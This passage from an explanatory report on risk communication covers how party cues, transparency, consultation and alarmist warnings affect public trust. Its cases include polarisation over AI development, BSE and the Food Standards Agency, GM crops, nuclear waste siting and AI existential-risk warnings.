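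All these texts were about the same virus, so its danger cannot explain the reversal. The experiment suggests that a politician could divide the public over a hazard without denying that it exists, by tying it to something people already disagree about. It recorded reactions to a brief text, so it does not show whether such a division would last.

### Do people ignore arguments against their leader?

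Many accounts of party cues assume that loyalty stops people from considering the other side's arguments. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested this assumption on more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden, and reported the results in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. The experiment covered 24 issues and 48 persuasive messages, and each participant gave an opinion on five issues.

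Before answering, participants saw their leader's position, a message arguing against it, both or neither. MIT's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?* describes one message that opposed waterboarding suspected terrorists, a practice Trump had defended. The message cited a Senate report in which the CIA had concluded that such methods rarely produced reliable intelligence.

The table uses invented averages to show what Tappin and colleagues were looking for. On the study's seven-point scale, higher numbers mean more support for the leader's position.

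| What participants saw | If the cue and argument add together | If loyalty blocks the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Leader's position only | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Opposing argument only | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Both | 4.3 | 4.6 |

The real results looked like the middle column. Leaders moved opinion, often by more than the arguments did, but the arguments had about the same effect whether or not people knew that their leader disagreed. In the invented example, people who saw both the leader's position and the opposing arguments still ended up closer to that position than people who saw neither. A leader can therefore bring supporters closer to his or her position even when they have taken the opposing arguments into account.

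*A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* (Brailey and Kelly, 2024) repeated the main analysis and added several further checks, and the results held. This makes an error in the analysis unlikely, but it did not repeat the experiment with new participants.

The result seems to conflict with the HPV experiment, where reading arguments widened the gap. One difference is that Tappin and colleagues provided arguments on only one side, while Kahan and colleagues provided arguments on both, so participants could give more weight to the ones they liked. Tappin and colleagues acknowledge in *Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) that other messages might have produced different results. Their participants also saw the leader's position without the justifications and talking points that partisan media usually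 add.

### When information weakens a cue

Information about a policy can reduce a party's influence. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which people relied less on party cues when they received policy information. Getting people to think harder did not reduce that reliance. Advice to "think for yourself" may therefore do little for voters who don't know what a policy involves.

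In an earlier experiment described by the London School of Economics (2019), Democrats followed their party whether it favored sales taxes or income taxes. Once they learned that sales taxes fall more heavily on the poor, their party had less influence on which tax they preferred.

These findings are harder to reconcile with the 2023 experiment than they first appear. If a cue does not reduce an argument's effect, the argument cannot reduce the cue's effect either. In the table's middle column, for example, the leader adds 0.6 points with or without the argument. Yet Tappin and McKay found that information made the cue less influential.

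The type of information may explain the difference. A party's support for a tax gives voters a rough idea of whom it will help, so they need that cue less when they have a clear description of the tax. An argument against the leader's position does not necessarily show whom the tax will help. This explanation is tentative. According to NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), the effect varied by issue, and some people may have used the details to work out which position suited their group rather than which policy was better.

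Voters also follow a party less when they suspect its motives. In three survey experiments, Robison (*Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*) found that a party's endorsement had less influence when people learned that lobbying and campaign donors were behind it.

### Leaders also decide which arguments people hear

In the climate and COVID-19 studies, partisans moved apart as their leaders disagreed, while Tappin and colleagues found that partisans respond to opposing arguments. Both findings can be true because everyone in an experiment is shown the argument, whereas in everyday life party leaders and news organisations influence who hears it.

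Suppose a good argument for regulating a pesticide raises support by half a point on a seven-point scale among readers of both parties. If 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans read it, average support rises by 0.4 points among Democrats and 0.1 among Republicans. The parties have moved 0.3 points apart, although nobody ignored the argument or judged it unfairly.

Unequal exposure probably does not fully explain the division. Levin and colleagues found that liberals and conservatives had seen different information about COVID-19 treatments but also interpreted the same information differently. Still, if exposure accounts for much of a division, putting evidence where the other party's supporters will see it should help, which it would not do if loyalty made people disregard evidence.

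### Are Americans dividing over AI?

By the autumn of 2026, American leaders had begun to take sides on how fast AI should develop. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that even leaders of companies developing the most advanced AI had called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Trump opposed a slowdown because of concerns that China would gain an advantage.

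*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults conducted by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research from 24 to 28 September. The poll found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans holding this view. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important priority for the government, with similar shares in both parties.

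Earlier polls found smaller gaps. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) found that Democrats were slightly more likely than Republicans to view AI negatively in February and March 2026. A YouGov (2026) poll found another small gap at the end of May. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, asked whether people put safety or innovation first.

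| Poll in 2026 | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, February–March | Negative view of AI | 45% | 38% | 7 points |
| YouGov, May–June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| *Trump and AI*, mid-September | Safety comes before innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| AP-NORC, late September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

The YouGov and AP-NORC questions are the most similar, and the gap between the parties was 17 points larger in the later poll. Most of that difference comes from Republicans, whose concern was 12 points lower. This would fit Republicans having started to follow Trump, but the two polls were by different pollsters and worded their questions differently. When YouGov asked a similar question three weeks before its poll at the end of May, 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast. The party figures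 from the end of May imply about 65% nationally, so even one pollster's results can vary by several points within a month.

The 22-point gap in the AP-NORC poll is too large to be a sampling accident. If each party's supporters made up about two-fifths of the sample, the margin of error for the gap would be 6 to 7 points. But the gap may not be due to Trump's position. Republicans were also more likely to want the government to prioritise economic growth and competition with China, and either goal could make rapid development more attractive.

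Many Republicans did not seem to know where Trump stood. In the mid-September poll, 42% of Republicans thought he put innovation first, 28% thought he put safety first, and 30% were unsure. Only 40% approved of his AI policy, while 77% approved of him as president. His position could therefore still influence many of them. *Is it the Message or the Messenger?* (Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst, 2023) compared immigration speeches by Barack Obama and Trump with the same words read by an actor. Hearing the leader instead of the actor made the most difference when the leader told his own party's supporters something unexpected.

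Neither party had a clear advantage on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) described a New York Times/Siena poll in which Republicans had a small lead on handling the issue. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

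A wider gap on the same question from the same pollster would be better evidence that division has started. With samples like AP-NORC's, the gap would have to grow from 22 points to about 31 before sampling error became an unlikely explanation. It would also help to know whose opinions had changed. If Republicans who follow political news became less worried than Republicans who do not, while Democrats who follow it became more worried, the pattern would resemble the one Tesler found for climate change. A similar change among people who ignore political news would suggest a different cause, such as their own experience of AI.

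It also matters whether parties disagree about the policy or the hazard. They can disagree about how fast to develop AI while agreeing that losing control of it would be dangerous. If Republicans stopped wanting the government to make human control a priority, the division would have spread from the policy to the hazard, as it did with climate change. Campaigners could hasten this by linking loss of control to environmental damage, which Democrats are more likely to see as a priority. Supporters of rapid development could do the same by presenting safety rules as helping China. That argument had not persuaded most voters in one Fox News poll, where eight in ten, including majorities in every group, preferred careful development to racing ahead of countries like China.

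## Do transparency and public consultation restore trust in regulators?

Regulators can lose the public's trust even when party leaders do nothing to undermine it. In 1986, British scientists identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", a fatal brain disease of cattle. For the next ten years, officials assured the public that beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister gave his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. On 20 March 1996, the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people, as a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. By October 2000, over 80 people, most of them young, had died or were thought to be dying, according to the BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000).

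The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* describes a government policy of "sedation" meant to prevent panic and protect beef exports. In passages quoted in Hansard (2000), the record of parliamentary debates, the inquiry concluded that ministers had sincerely thought the risk was remote, but it called the campaign of reassurance a mistake that had left the public feeling betrayed.

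Officials at first expected BSE to behave like scrapie, a sheep disease not known to infect people. The BSE Inquiry found that they did not conceal the growing evidence against this theory. But they did not tell the public that the danger to humans now seemed more likely.

The UK government that took office in May 1997 promised "openness and transparency of information to consumers" in a Queen's Speech reproduced by the University of Reading, and it set up the Food Standards Agency (FSA) in April 2000. When asked whether the agency would have stopped BSE from escalating, its deputy chair, Suzi Leather, pointed to its culture of openness. She told the trade news site Just Food that the public has a right to know "what we know and what we don't".

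### Trust in the Food Standards Agency

In *Establishing a single, independent food standards agency*, Krebs, the first chairman of the Food Standards Agency (FSA), credits the agency with increasing public trust. The claim is hard to check because the government had no comparable surveys from before 2000, as a minister admitted in Hansard (2002). In an early FSA survey reported by Just Food, 52% of people were not confident in the food safety measures then in place. By the second annual survey, about 80% of those who had heard of the agency trusted it.

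The later figures in the table come from Atkinson's *Quarterly public attitudes tracker* (2010) and four Food Standards Agency reports: *Biannual Public Attitudes Tracker* (2017), *Public attitudes tracker* (2020), *Food and You 2* (2026) and *Consumer Insights Tracker* (2026).

| Date | People asked | Share who trusted the FSA |
|---|---|---|
| Published February 2002 | Aware of the FSA | about 80% |
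| March 2010 | Aware of the FSA | 50% |
| May 2017 | Aware of the FSA | 67% |
| November 2019 | Aware of the FSA | 73% |
| May–August 2025 | Know something about the FSA | 79% |
| June 2026 | Know something about the FSA | 63% |

The surveys behind these numbers used different methods, so the apparent collapse, recovery and second fall may not reflect real changes in trust. The 2010 survey asked for a rating from 1 to 7, while the later ones asked how much people trusted the agency to do its job. Trust on the seven-point scale had fallen to 44% in December 2009 and was back at 50% three months later. Atkinson thought the method was probably the reason. Bryson and Purdon (2010) reviewed the questions for the agency in *Quarterly Public Attitudes Tracker* and noted that the scale ran to an extreme, "an organisation I trust completely".

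The surveys in the last two rows overlap. *Food and You 2* found 79% in the summer of 2025, while the Food Standards Agency's monthly online panel found around 60%, a level the agency reports had held since August 2023. The two surveys ask almost the same question, so the gap of nearly 20 points probably comes from who answers and how. The gap is larger than the change between any two readings the agency treats as comparable.

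Concern about BSE fell from 61% in 2000 to 45% in 2002, according to FeedNavigator's *Is food safety less of a worry now?* (2003), and in a different survey in 2019 only 12% were concerned. But the epidemic in cattle was also ending, and fewer people were dying than many had feared. In most of the surveys in the table, more than half of the people who knew of the FSA trusted it, but this does not show that openness is the reason.

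### Publishing data, giving reasons and admitting doubt

Openness covers several practices that a regulator can adopt separately, such as publishing its data, explaining how it reached a decision, and admitting what it does not know. During the BSE crisis, officials published a fair amount of data but rarely admitted what they did not know.

Frewer (2004) argues in *Consumers, Food, Trust and Safety* that secrecy increases distrust but that openness alone does not create trust. People trust an institution that seems honest, competent and concerned for their welfare, and they learn little about those qualities from a database of residue measurements. Publishing an assessment also exposes the judgements behind it, such as which tests the assessors chose and how they allowed for unusually sensitive people. Readers who thought risk assessment was pure measurement may become more suspicious unless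 someone explains those choices.

In experiments, publishing more information has done little to increase trust in government. *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues, 2013) reports experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea in which transparency had a weak and sometimes negative effect on trust. The effects differed between the two countries, which suggests that national culture matters. Explaining a decision may work better. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), de Fine Licht and colleagues found that decision makers could gain acceptance by giving their reasons afterwards, without letting the public watch them deliberate. This is convenient for regulators, but it could also help them win acceptance for bad decisions.

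*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports that giving a numerical range with a figure reduced readers' trust only slightly, although officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. In four experiments and a trial on the BBC News website, some readers saw a single figure, some saw it with a range, and others saw a verbal warning that the true number could be higher or lower. Readers noticed the uncertainty, and the verbal warning reduced trust more than the range did. People's existing views on contested topics such as immigration affected how much they trusted the figures, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

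In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. Giving a range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it had no effect on trust in the source. A regulator can therefore say "between 40 and 60 cases" instead of "50 cases" with almost no loss of trust.

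Regulators should not expect to gain much trust by disclosing uncertainty. Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, note that there is little evidence that communicating scientific uncertainty increases trust in experts. Measuring trust after a single reading may be a poor test, though, because a range is most useful to a regulator later, when the true figure is known. If that figure turned out to be 58, an agency that had said "50" would have to explain the error, whereas a range could have included 58.

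### Why openness can raise trust and lower acceptance

Petersen and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, measured acceptance and trust in the same experiments. More than 13,000 Americans and Danes read about a COVID-19 vaccine in texts that were either vague and reassuring, open about the vaccine's good features, or open about its bad ones.

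Openly giving people negative information about the vaccine made them less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it reduced trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. An authority therefore has no reason to be vague about good news, but when the news is bad, it has to choose between getting people to accept the vaccine now and keeping their trust later.

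The two effects are compatible because people who hear that "one person in ten had a fever for two days" learn that the vaccine is less pleasant than they had hoped and that the authority admits it. A statement against the speaker's apparent interest is easier to believe, as with the manufacturer that warns about its own pesticide.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a disclosure raises trust by 0.2 standard deviations and perceived risk by 0.3. If each standard deviation of trust adds 0.2 to acceptance and each standard deviation of perceived risk subtracts 0.5, acceptance changes by 0.04 − 0.15 = −0.11. Surveys often find only a modest link between trust and acceptance, so a gain in trust will seldom offset the effect of alarming news straight away.

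A regulator's reassurances are informative only if it sometimes gives bad news, so the benefit of giving bad news comes when the regulator next has something reassuring to say. Suppose people think a food has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If the ministry would call it safe whatever the evidence showed, its assurance should not change their estimate. If the ministry calls safe foods safe 95% of the time and dangerous foods safe only 20% of the time, the same assurance should lower their estimate to about 2%.

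Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the reason for openness. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* points out that some advocates hope openness will increase vaccination, others want to protect trust in science, and others consider it an ethical duty. The results from Petersen and colleagues support openness as a way to protect trust, but not as a way to increase vaccination. They don't affect the ethical argument, since a patient's right to know about a side effect does not depend on how the patient reacts.

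Studies outside the laboratory are less conclusive. *Deliberation, context, emotion and trust*, an interview study of adults in Germany, found that people needed open information to trust the process but also reacted sensitively to news of side effects. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, almost 35% of 763 vaccine-hesitant people said that scientists' and politicians' communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, about 91% blamed incomprehensible communication and 61% felt that key information was missing. But people who have already decided against a vaccine may blame poor communication because it seems a more acceptable reason, and the survey had no comparison group that had received better communication.

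### The GM Nation debate

Consultation goes further than disclosure because officials also ask the public what it thinks. Frewer describes it as the policy community's second remedy for distrust, after transparency. It seemed especially suited to GM food, where consumers objected mainly to having no control over whether they ate it.

In the summer of 2003, the British government sponsored a national debate called *GM Nation?* on whether farmers should grow GM crops commercially. It included about 675 public meetings, and about 37,000 people returned questionnaires. More than half of them never wanted to see GM crops grown in the United Kingdom. The organisers also recruited small groups of people who had not been involved in the issue. They met twice and generally became more worried about the risks as they learned more, although they also saw more potential benefits.

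People who choose to spend an evening discussing GM crops are unlikely to be typical of the public. Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2004) evaluated the debate independently in *A Deliberative Future?* and criticised the organisers for playing down this problem. *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making* (Pidgeon and colleagues, 2005) describes a survey of 1,363 people, conducted soon after the debate, which found a more ambivalent public. Just over a third opposed GM food, and a slightly larger share neither supported nor opposed it. The public unease was real, but fewer people firmly rejected the technology than the debate had suggested.

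The consultation could hardly have restored national trust, even if it raised trust among those who took part. If all 37,000 respondents had gained 10 points of trust in the government on a 100-point scale, the average across about 46 million adults would have risen by less than 0.01 points. A consultation can affect other people's trust only if they hear about it and think it was fair, and most of the public had never heard of this one.

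The outcome may not have increased trust among those who did take part. In March 2004, the government agreed in principle to let farmers grow one variety of GM maize, with conditions. The company that owned the maize then withdrew it for commercial reasons. Someone who had argued against GM crops at a meeting could reasonably conclude that the meeting had made no difference. Such a decision can still be defensible, since the respondents did not represent the country and the government also had scientific and economic reviews to consider. But consultation leads people to expect influence, so officials who appear to ignore the opinions they asked for may end up less trusted than if they had never asked.

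### Communities that can say no to nuclear waste

Some countries have gone beyond consulting communities about where to bury nuclear waste and given them some power over the decision. A 1987 Finnish law lets a municipal council veto a nuclear facility in its area. The council of Eurajoki voted 20 to 7 in favour of a repository in January 2000, and parliament approved the project the following year.

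Sweden also gives municipalities a veto, although the government can override it in exceptional cases. Residents of Storuman and Malå voted against further studies in the 1990s, and the waste company left. It later chose a site in Östhammar, whose council approved it in 2020. In Canada, the Nuclear Waste Management Organization invited communities to volunteer in 2010, and 22 expressed interest. In 2024, it chose a site in northwestern Ontario after the town of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation agreed to go ahead.

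A veto may help because residents who can stop the waste company do not have to trust its intentions. It resembles the enforced laws and fair procedures that support confidence in the TCC model. It also works for people who never attend a meeting, since they only need to know that the council can refuse. When the company left Storuman and Malå, it gave every other Swedish municipality evidence that a refusal would be respected.

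However, we cannot tell from these successes how much difference the veto made. Eurajoki and Östhammar already had nuclear power stations, so many residents worked in the industry or knew someone who did. The Canadian process began with volunteers and offered the host communities large payments. If a country has 300 towns and most people in 20 of them would welcome a repository, inviting volunteers will find some of those 20 even if the consultation changes nobody's mind. Inviting volunteers is therefore a good way to find a site, but high support in the chosen town mostly shows that the search found a willing town. A fair test would compare similar towns with and without a veto, and no government has run one.

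A careful process also doesn't guarantee strong support. In South Bruce, the other finalist in Canada, only 51.2% voted in favour after more than a decade of engagement. Some fears may also form before people judge the process. In the survey near Fukushima, people who worried about genetic harm from radiation had about a fifth of the odds of trusting official information about the local storage site, according to *Understanding public trust in information about interim nuclear waste storage*.

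A host community's consent also does little to resolve its neighbours' concerns. Towns and Indigenous communities along the transport routes to Ignace share some of the risk but had no comparable vote. Consent is easier to get when fewer people hold a veto, but more people are then left out of the agreement. Extending the veto to everyone affected would be fairer but could block every site.

### Is more trust the right aim?

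The philosopher Onora O'Neill objects to the aim of restoring trust. In her BBC lectures, published as *A Question of Trust* (2002), she argues that people should trust the trustworthy and distrust the untrustworthy, so more trust is good only if it is well placed. If a ministry had persuaded everyone to believe its mistaken assurances about beef, public trust would have been high but misplaced.

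O'Neill also denies that disclosure by itself leads to better-placed trust. Disclosure ends secrecy, but deception does more to damage trust, and it can continue in public. Officials who know that their emails will be published may write less candidly, and an important document can be hard to find among many others. In O'Neill's view, people need information that they can follow and check, and a chance to question whoever provides it. A toxicology file is hard to check, so in practice most people would depend on journalists, campaigners and rival experts to check it for them.

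Hyde's *Lying increases trust in science* (2025) argues that disclosing good news about science increases trust, while disclosing bad news, such as conflicts of interest, reduces it. An institution that cared only about trust would therefore hide the bad news. Hyde blames the public's idealised picture of science and recommends correcting that picture instead of lying. In a partial exception, experiments by Petersen and colleagues found that bad news about a vaccine increased trust. The results may differ because a side effect, unlike a conflict of interest, is a fault in the product rather than in the speaker.

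*New Transparency Policies: Risk Communication's Doom?* (2014), by the risk researcher Ragnar Löfstedt and Bouder, criticises regulators for releasing raw material without explaining what it means. If a medicines agency publishes a list of suspected side effects before investigating them, some patients may stop taking a drug that is helping them. Journalists and campaigners will interpret the list if the agency does not. Löfstedt wants regulators to explain the information as they release it, but this requires more staff and gives regulators more opportunity to slant it in their favour.

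In *Risk Management in Post-Trust Societies* (2005), Löfstedt argues that the remedy should depend on the cause of the distrust. Consultation can help if people think a regulator is biased, but it will do little if they think the regulator is incompetent, because asking for the public's views doesn't show that the regulator can do its job.

Bearth and Siegrist reject the idea of a "post-trust" society. They cite surveys in which trust in governments fluctuated and confidence in American scientists stayed stable. The Pew Research Center found a continuous decline in Americans' trust in political institutions, but not in groups such as scientists. They argue that complaints about vanishing trust amount to a "trust deficit model", which repeats the mistake of the old deficit model with trust in place of knowledge. In both models, experts decide how much knowledge or trust is right.

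More trust can be harmful. Bearth and Siegrist cite a review of natural hazard research in which people who trusted the authorities more were less willing to take precautions themselves. For example, someone who relies on a flood barrier may not move their furniture upstairs. Bearth and Siegrist would rather help people to be sceptical, for instance by teaching them to ask whether they recognise the organisation behind a news story.

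Bearth and Siegrist's main example is the European reaction to the Fukushima accident of March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami led to the meltdown of three reactors in Japan. American newspapers mostly treated the accident as an isolated natural disaster, while German ones discussed what it meant for German energy policy. Chancellor Angela Merkel, until then a strong supporter of nuclear power, announced that she no longer accepted its remaining risk, and Germany sped up its nuclear phase-out. Bearth and Siegrist think politicians acted partly because they feared losing the public's trust just before elections.

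Surveys before and after the accident suggest that acceptance of nuclear power fell more because people saw smaller benefits than because they saw greater risks. A government commission had told Germans that they could replace nuclear power quickly, cleanly and at little cost, so even a small risk seemed unnecessary. A campaign to rebuild trust in reactor operators would probably not have addressed the main reason for the decline.

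The argument about politicians' motives is more speculative. Bearth and Siegrist rely on the timing and on press reports, but a chancellor who had changed her mind about the risk would have acted the same way. Many Germans had also opposed nuclear power for decades, so Merkel may have been giving voters what they wanted.

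## Does sounding alarmist cost a messenger credibility?

People who warn of a danger risk losing the public's trust by sounding alarmist, just as British ministers lost it over BSE by being too reassuring. An audience may reject a warning because it is frightening, because earlier warnings came to nothing, or because it suspects that the speaker wants money, attention or votes. Critics who call someone alarmist often mean several of these at once, but the remedies differ. For example, advice on what to do may make a frightening message easier to accept, but it will not help a speaker whose earlier predictions failed.

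### Do people reject frightening messages?

The best-known evidence that sounding alarmist reduces a messenger's credibility comes from two small experiments on climate change. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) proposed that news of a coming catastrophe threatens people's belief that the world is just and orderly, and that people protect this belief by doubting the news. In the first experiment, 97 Berkeley students read an article that began with findings from the United Nations climate panel. Half the articles ended with apocalyptic consequences and half with possible solutions (Association for Psychological Science, *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*). The doomsday ending made readers more sceptical about global warming, particularly those who believed strongly in a just world (Resilience, *Dire messages about global warming can backfire, new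 study shows*).

Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes a second experiment, which tried to change how strongly 45 people believed in a just world. They unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail" or "Often, justice will not prevail". Those who had unscrambled the first kind were more sceptical after watching alarming videos about the climate.

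About 48 people read each ending in the first experiment, so it could reliably detect only differences of nearly 0.6 standard deviations or more. Showing that the effect depends on a person's belief in a just world takes an even larger sample. Feinberg and Willer later joined a team that called the original studies underpowered and planned to repeat them with 6,860 people (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*). Voelkel and colleagues tested three other highly cited strategies for climate messages in five replication studies with 3,216 people, and found only limited evidence that they were persuasive. Willer, who also worked on that project, told Reinhart and Pobis (2026), in *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides*, that he was "quite open" to finding that psychological techniques don't help.

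Health researchers have studied fear appeals, which are messages that stress the harm people will suffer if they ignore the advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people and found that fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. If half of an audience would have followed the advice anyway, a shift that size would raise the share to about 61%.

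Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested several theories of when fear should backfire. The data did not support the theory that very frightening messages do worse than moderately frightening ones because people stop listening. Fear appeals were less effective without an efficacy statement, which assures people that they can take the recommended action or that it will work, but they did not backfire, as another theory predicts they would. Fear appeals also had a larger effect when they advised people to do something once, such as getting vaccinated, than when people had to keep doing it.

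*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-long dispute over fear appeals, in which opponents argue that fear provokes defensive reactions and works only in rare cases. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what researchers measure. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies counted vaccinations, and in that study the frightening version of a tetanus flipchart made no difference.

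A much larger climate experiment found a similar gap between words and effort. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other intervention, and even sceptics became more willing to share. But it reduced the number of trees people earned by searching screens of numbers for certain combinations, a tedious task in which the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed. It also reduced support for climate policies among people with low or moderate belief in climate change.

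The interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest to complete, so participants may have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues allowed for the time spent, however, some of the negative effects remained. They suggest that people who have just read about an enormous problem may think a few trees are pointless. This would help to reconcile the result with the health research, because quitting smoking removes much of a smoker's personal danger, while planting a tree removes almost none of the danger from climate change.

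These experiments measured what people thought or did about the hazard. They did not measure whether people thought less of the messenger for frightening them, so even a message that backfires may leave the messenger's reputation intact.

### Warnings that came to nothing

In experiments on false alarms described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers to expect a painful electric shock, called it off, and then threatened them again. Bodily signs of fear, such as a faster heartbeat, were weaker the second time. The experiments show how quickly a warning can lose its force when people have little to judge it by except one earlier threat from the same person.

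Tornadoes provide evidence from outside the laboratory. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in parts of the United States where different proportions of tornado warnings had been false, allowing for other influences on casualties. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more. Simmons and Sutter did not observe how people responded to warnings, so they could not confirm the obvious explanation that residents had stopped taking shelter. Places with many false alarms may also differ in ways that the analysis missed.

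In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) controlled how many false alarms participants received. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a computer system. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost much more. People who received many false alarms trusted the advice less and followed it less often, but a modest reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing improved participants' decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice. A forecaster may therefore gain more by saying how likely the danger is than by issuing slightly fewer warnings.

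In *Apocalypse now? Communicating extreme forecasts*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 predictions of environmental catastrophe made since 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the catastrophe, and about 43% of the forecasts had mentioned no uncertainty. Forecasts made before 2000 put the catastrophe an average of 22 years away, and later ones put it 21 years away. Rode and Fischbeck warn that such a record may make people unwilling to take future forecasts seriously. However, their list does not show how much the failures reduced trust, or in whom. A cautious climatologist may lose credibility because of a campaigner's failed prediction if the public remembers only that "the scientists" were wrong.

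### How much should a failed prediction cost?

Suppose a listener hears that a disaster has a 10% chance of happening this year. The forecaster may be honest, in which case the chance really is 10%, or may have inflated a chance of 1% to get attention. The year passes without a disaster. This had a 90% chance of happening if the forecaster was honest and a 99% chance if not, so the odds that the forecaster is honest should be multiplied by:

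0.90 ÷ 0.99 = 0.91

After ten independent forecasts of this kind and no disasters, a listener should multiply the odds that the forecaster is honest by 0.91 ten times, or by about 0.39 in total. A listener who began with even odds should still put the chance of honesty at 28%. One disaster would multiply the odds by ten (0.10 ÷ 0.01), more than offsetting the ten quiet years.

However, many listeners do not interpret "10%" as a 10% chance. Someone who takes it to mean that the disaster is almost certain, say 90% likely, expects an honest forecaster to be wrong only one year in ten.

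| What happens | Belief that the forecaster is honest, if "10%" means 10% | If the listener hears "10%" as 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Before any forecast | 50% | 50% |
| One year without a disaster | 48% | 9% |
| Ten years without a disaster | 28% | Almost 0% |
| One year with a disaster | 91% | 99% |

A listener who mishears a probability as a promise that the disaster will happen will decide after one quiet year that the forecast was wrong. That year then damages the forecaster's credibility as much as 24 quiet years should. The forecaster's wording can encourage this mistake. People can easily remember "We could lose the city" as "they said we would lose the city", especially after a newspaper has shortened it for a headline.

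Even a listener who understands the numbers in a warning can overcount the forecaster's failures. Ten warnings that all rest on one mistaken assumption are closer to one failure than to ten. A quiet year is also weak evidence against the forecaster if the warning led people to fix the problem, as many programmers say happened with the Y2K computer bug. A forecaster who warns of human extinction can lose credibility as the years pass but can't regain it by being right, because no one would be alive to see that the warning was correct.

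The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows how little a run of safe flights proves. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000 flights, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated about 1 in 100 (Price, 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). Suppose an engineer and a manager had publicly given those figures as estimates before the first launch. The 24 safe flights before the disaster should have lowered the odds that the engineer was right rather than the manager by only about a fifth, and the explosion should then have raised those odds a thousandfold.

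### Is talk of AI catastrophe just hype?

A speaker with a perfect record can still seem to have a motive for raising the alarm. Experiments by Van Antwerpen and colleagues suggest that this suspicion can lower trust in the speaker without changing people's beliefs much.

Critics have accused people who warn of existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, of alarmism. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It described warnings of existential risk as "fearmongering narratives" and compared them to a magician's trick that draws attention away from the real issues. In a passage that Price quotes, it argued that the image of an all-powerful machine benefits technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. *How could the United Nations Global Digital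 Compact prevent cultural imposition* similarly argues that wealthy groups in richer countries attract capital to the digital economy by talking about extinction while poorer countries bear the harm. It also cites a House of Lords committee that considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated but did not rule out catastrophe.

If the critics are right, a company could impress investors by warning that its own AI may be too powerful to control, whereas warning that a pesticide may be poisonous will not help its manufacturer sell it.

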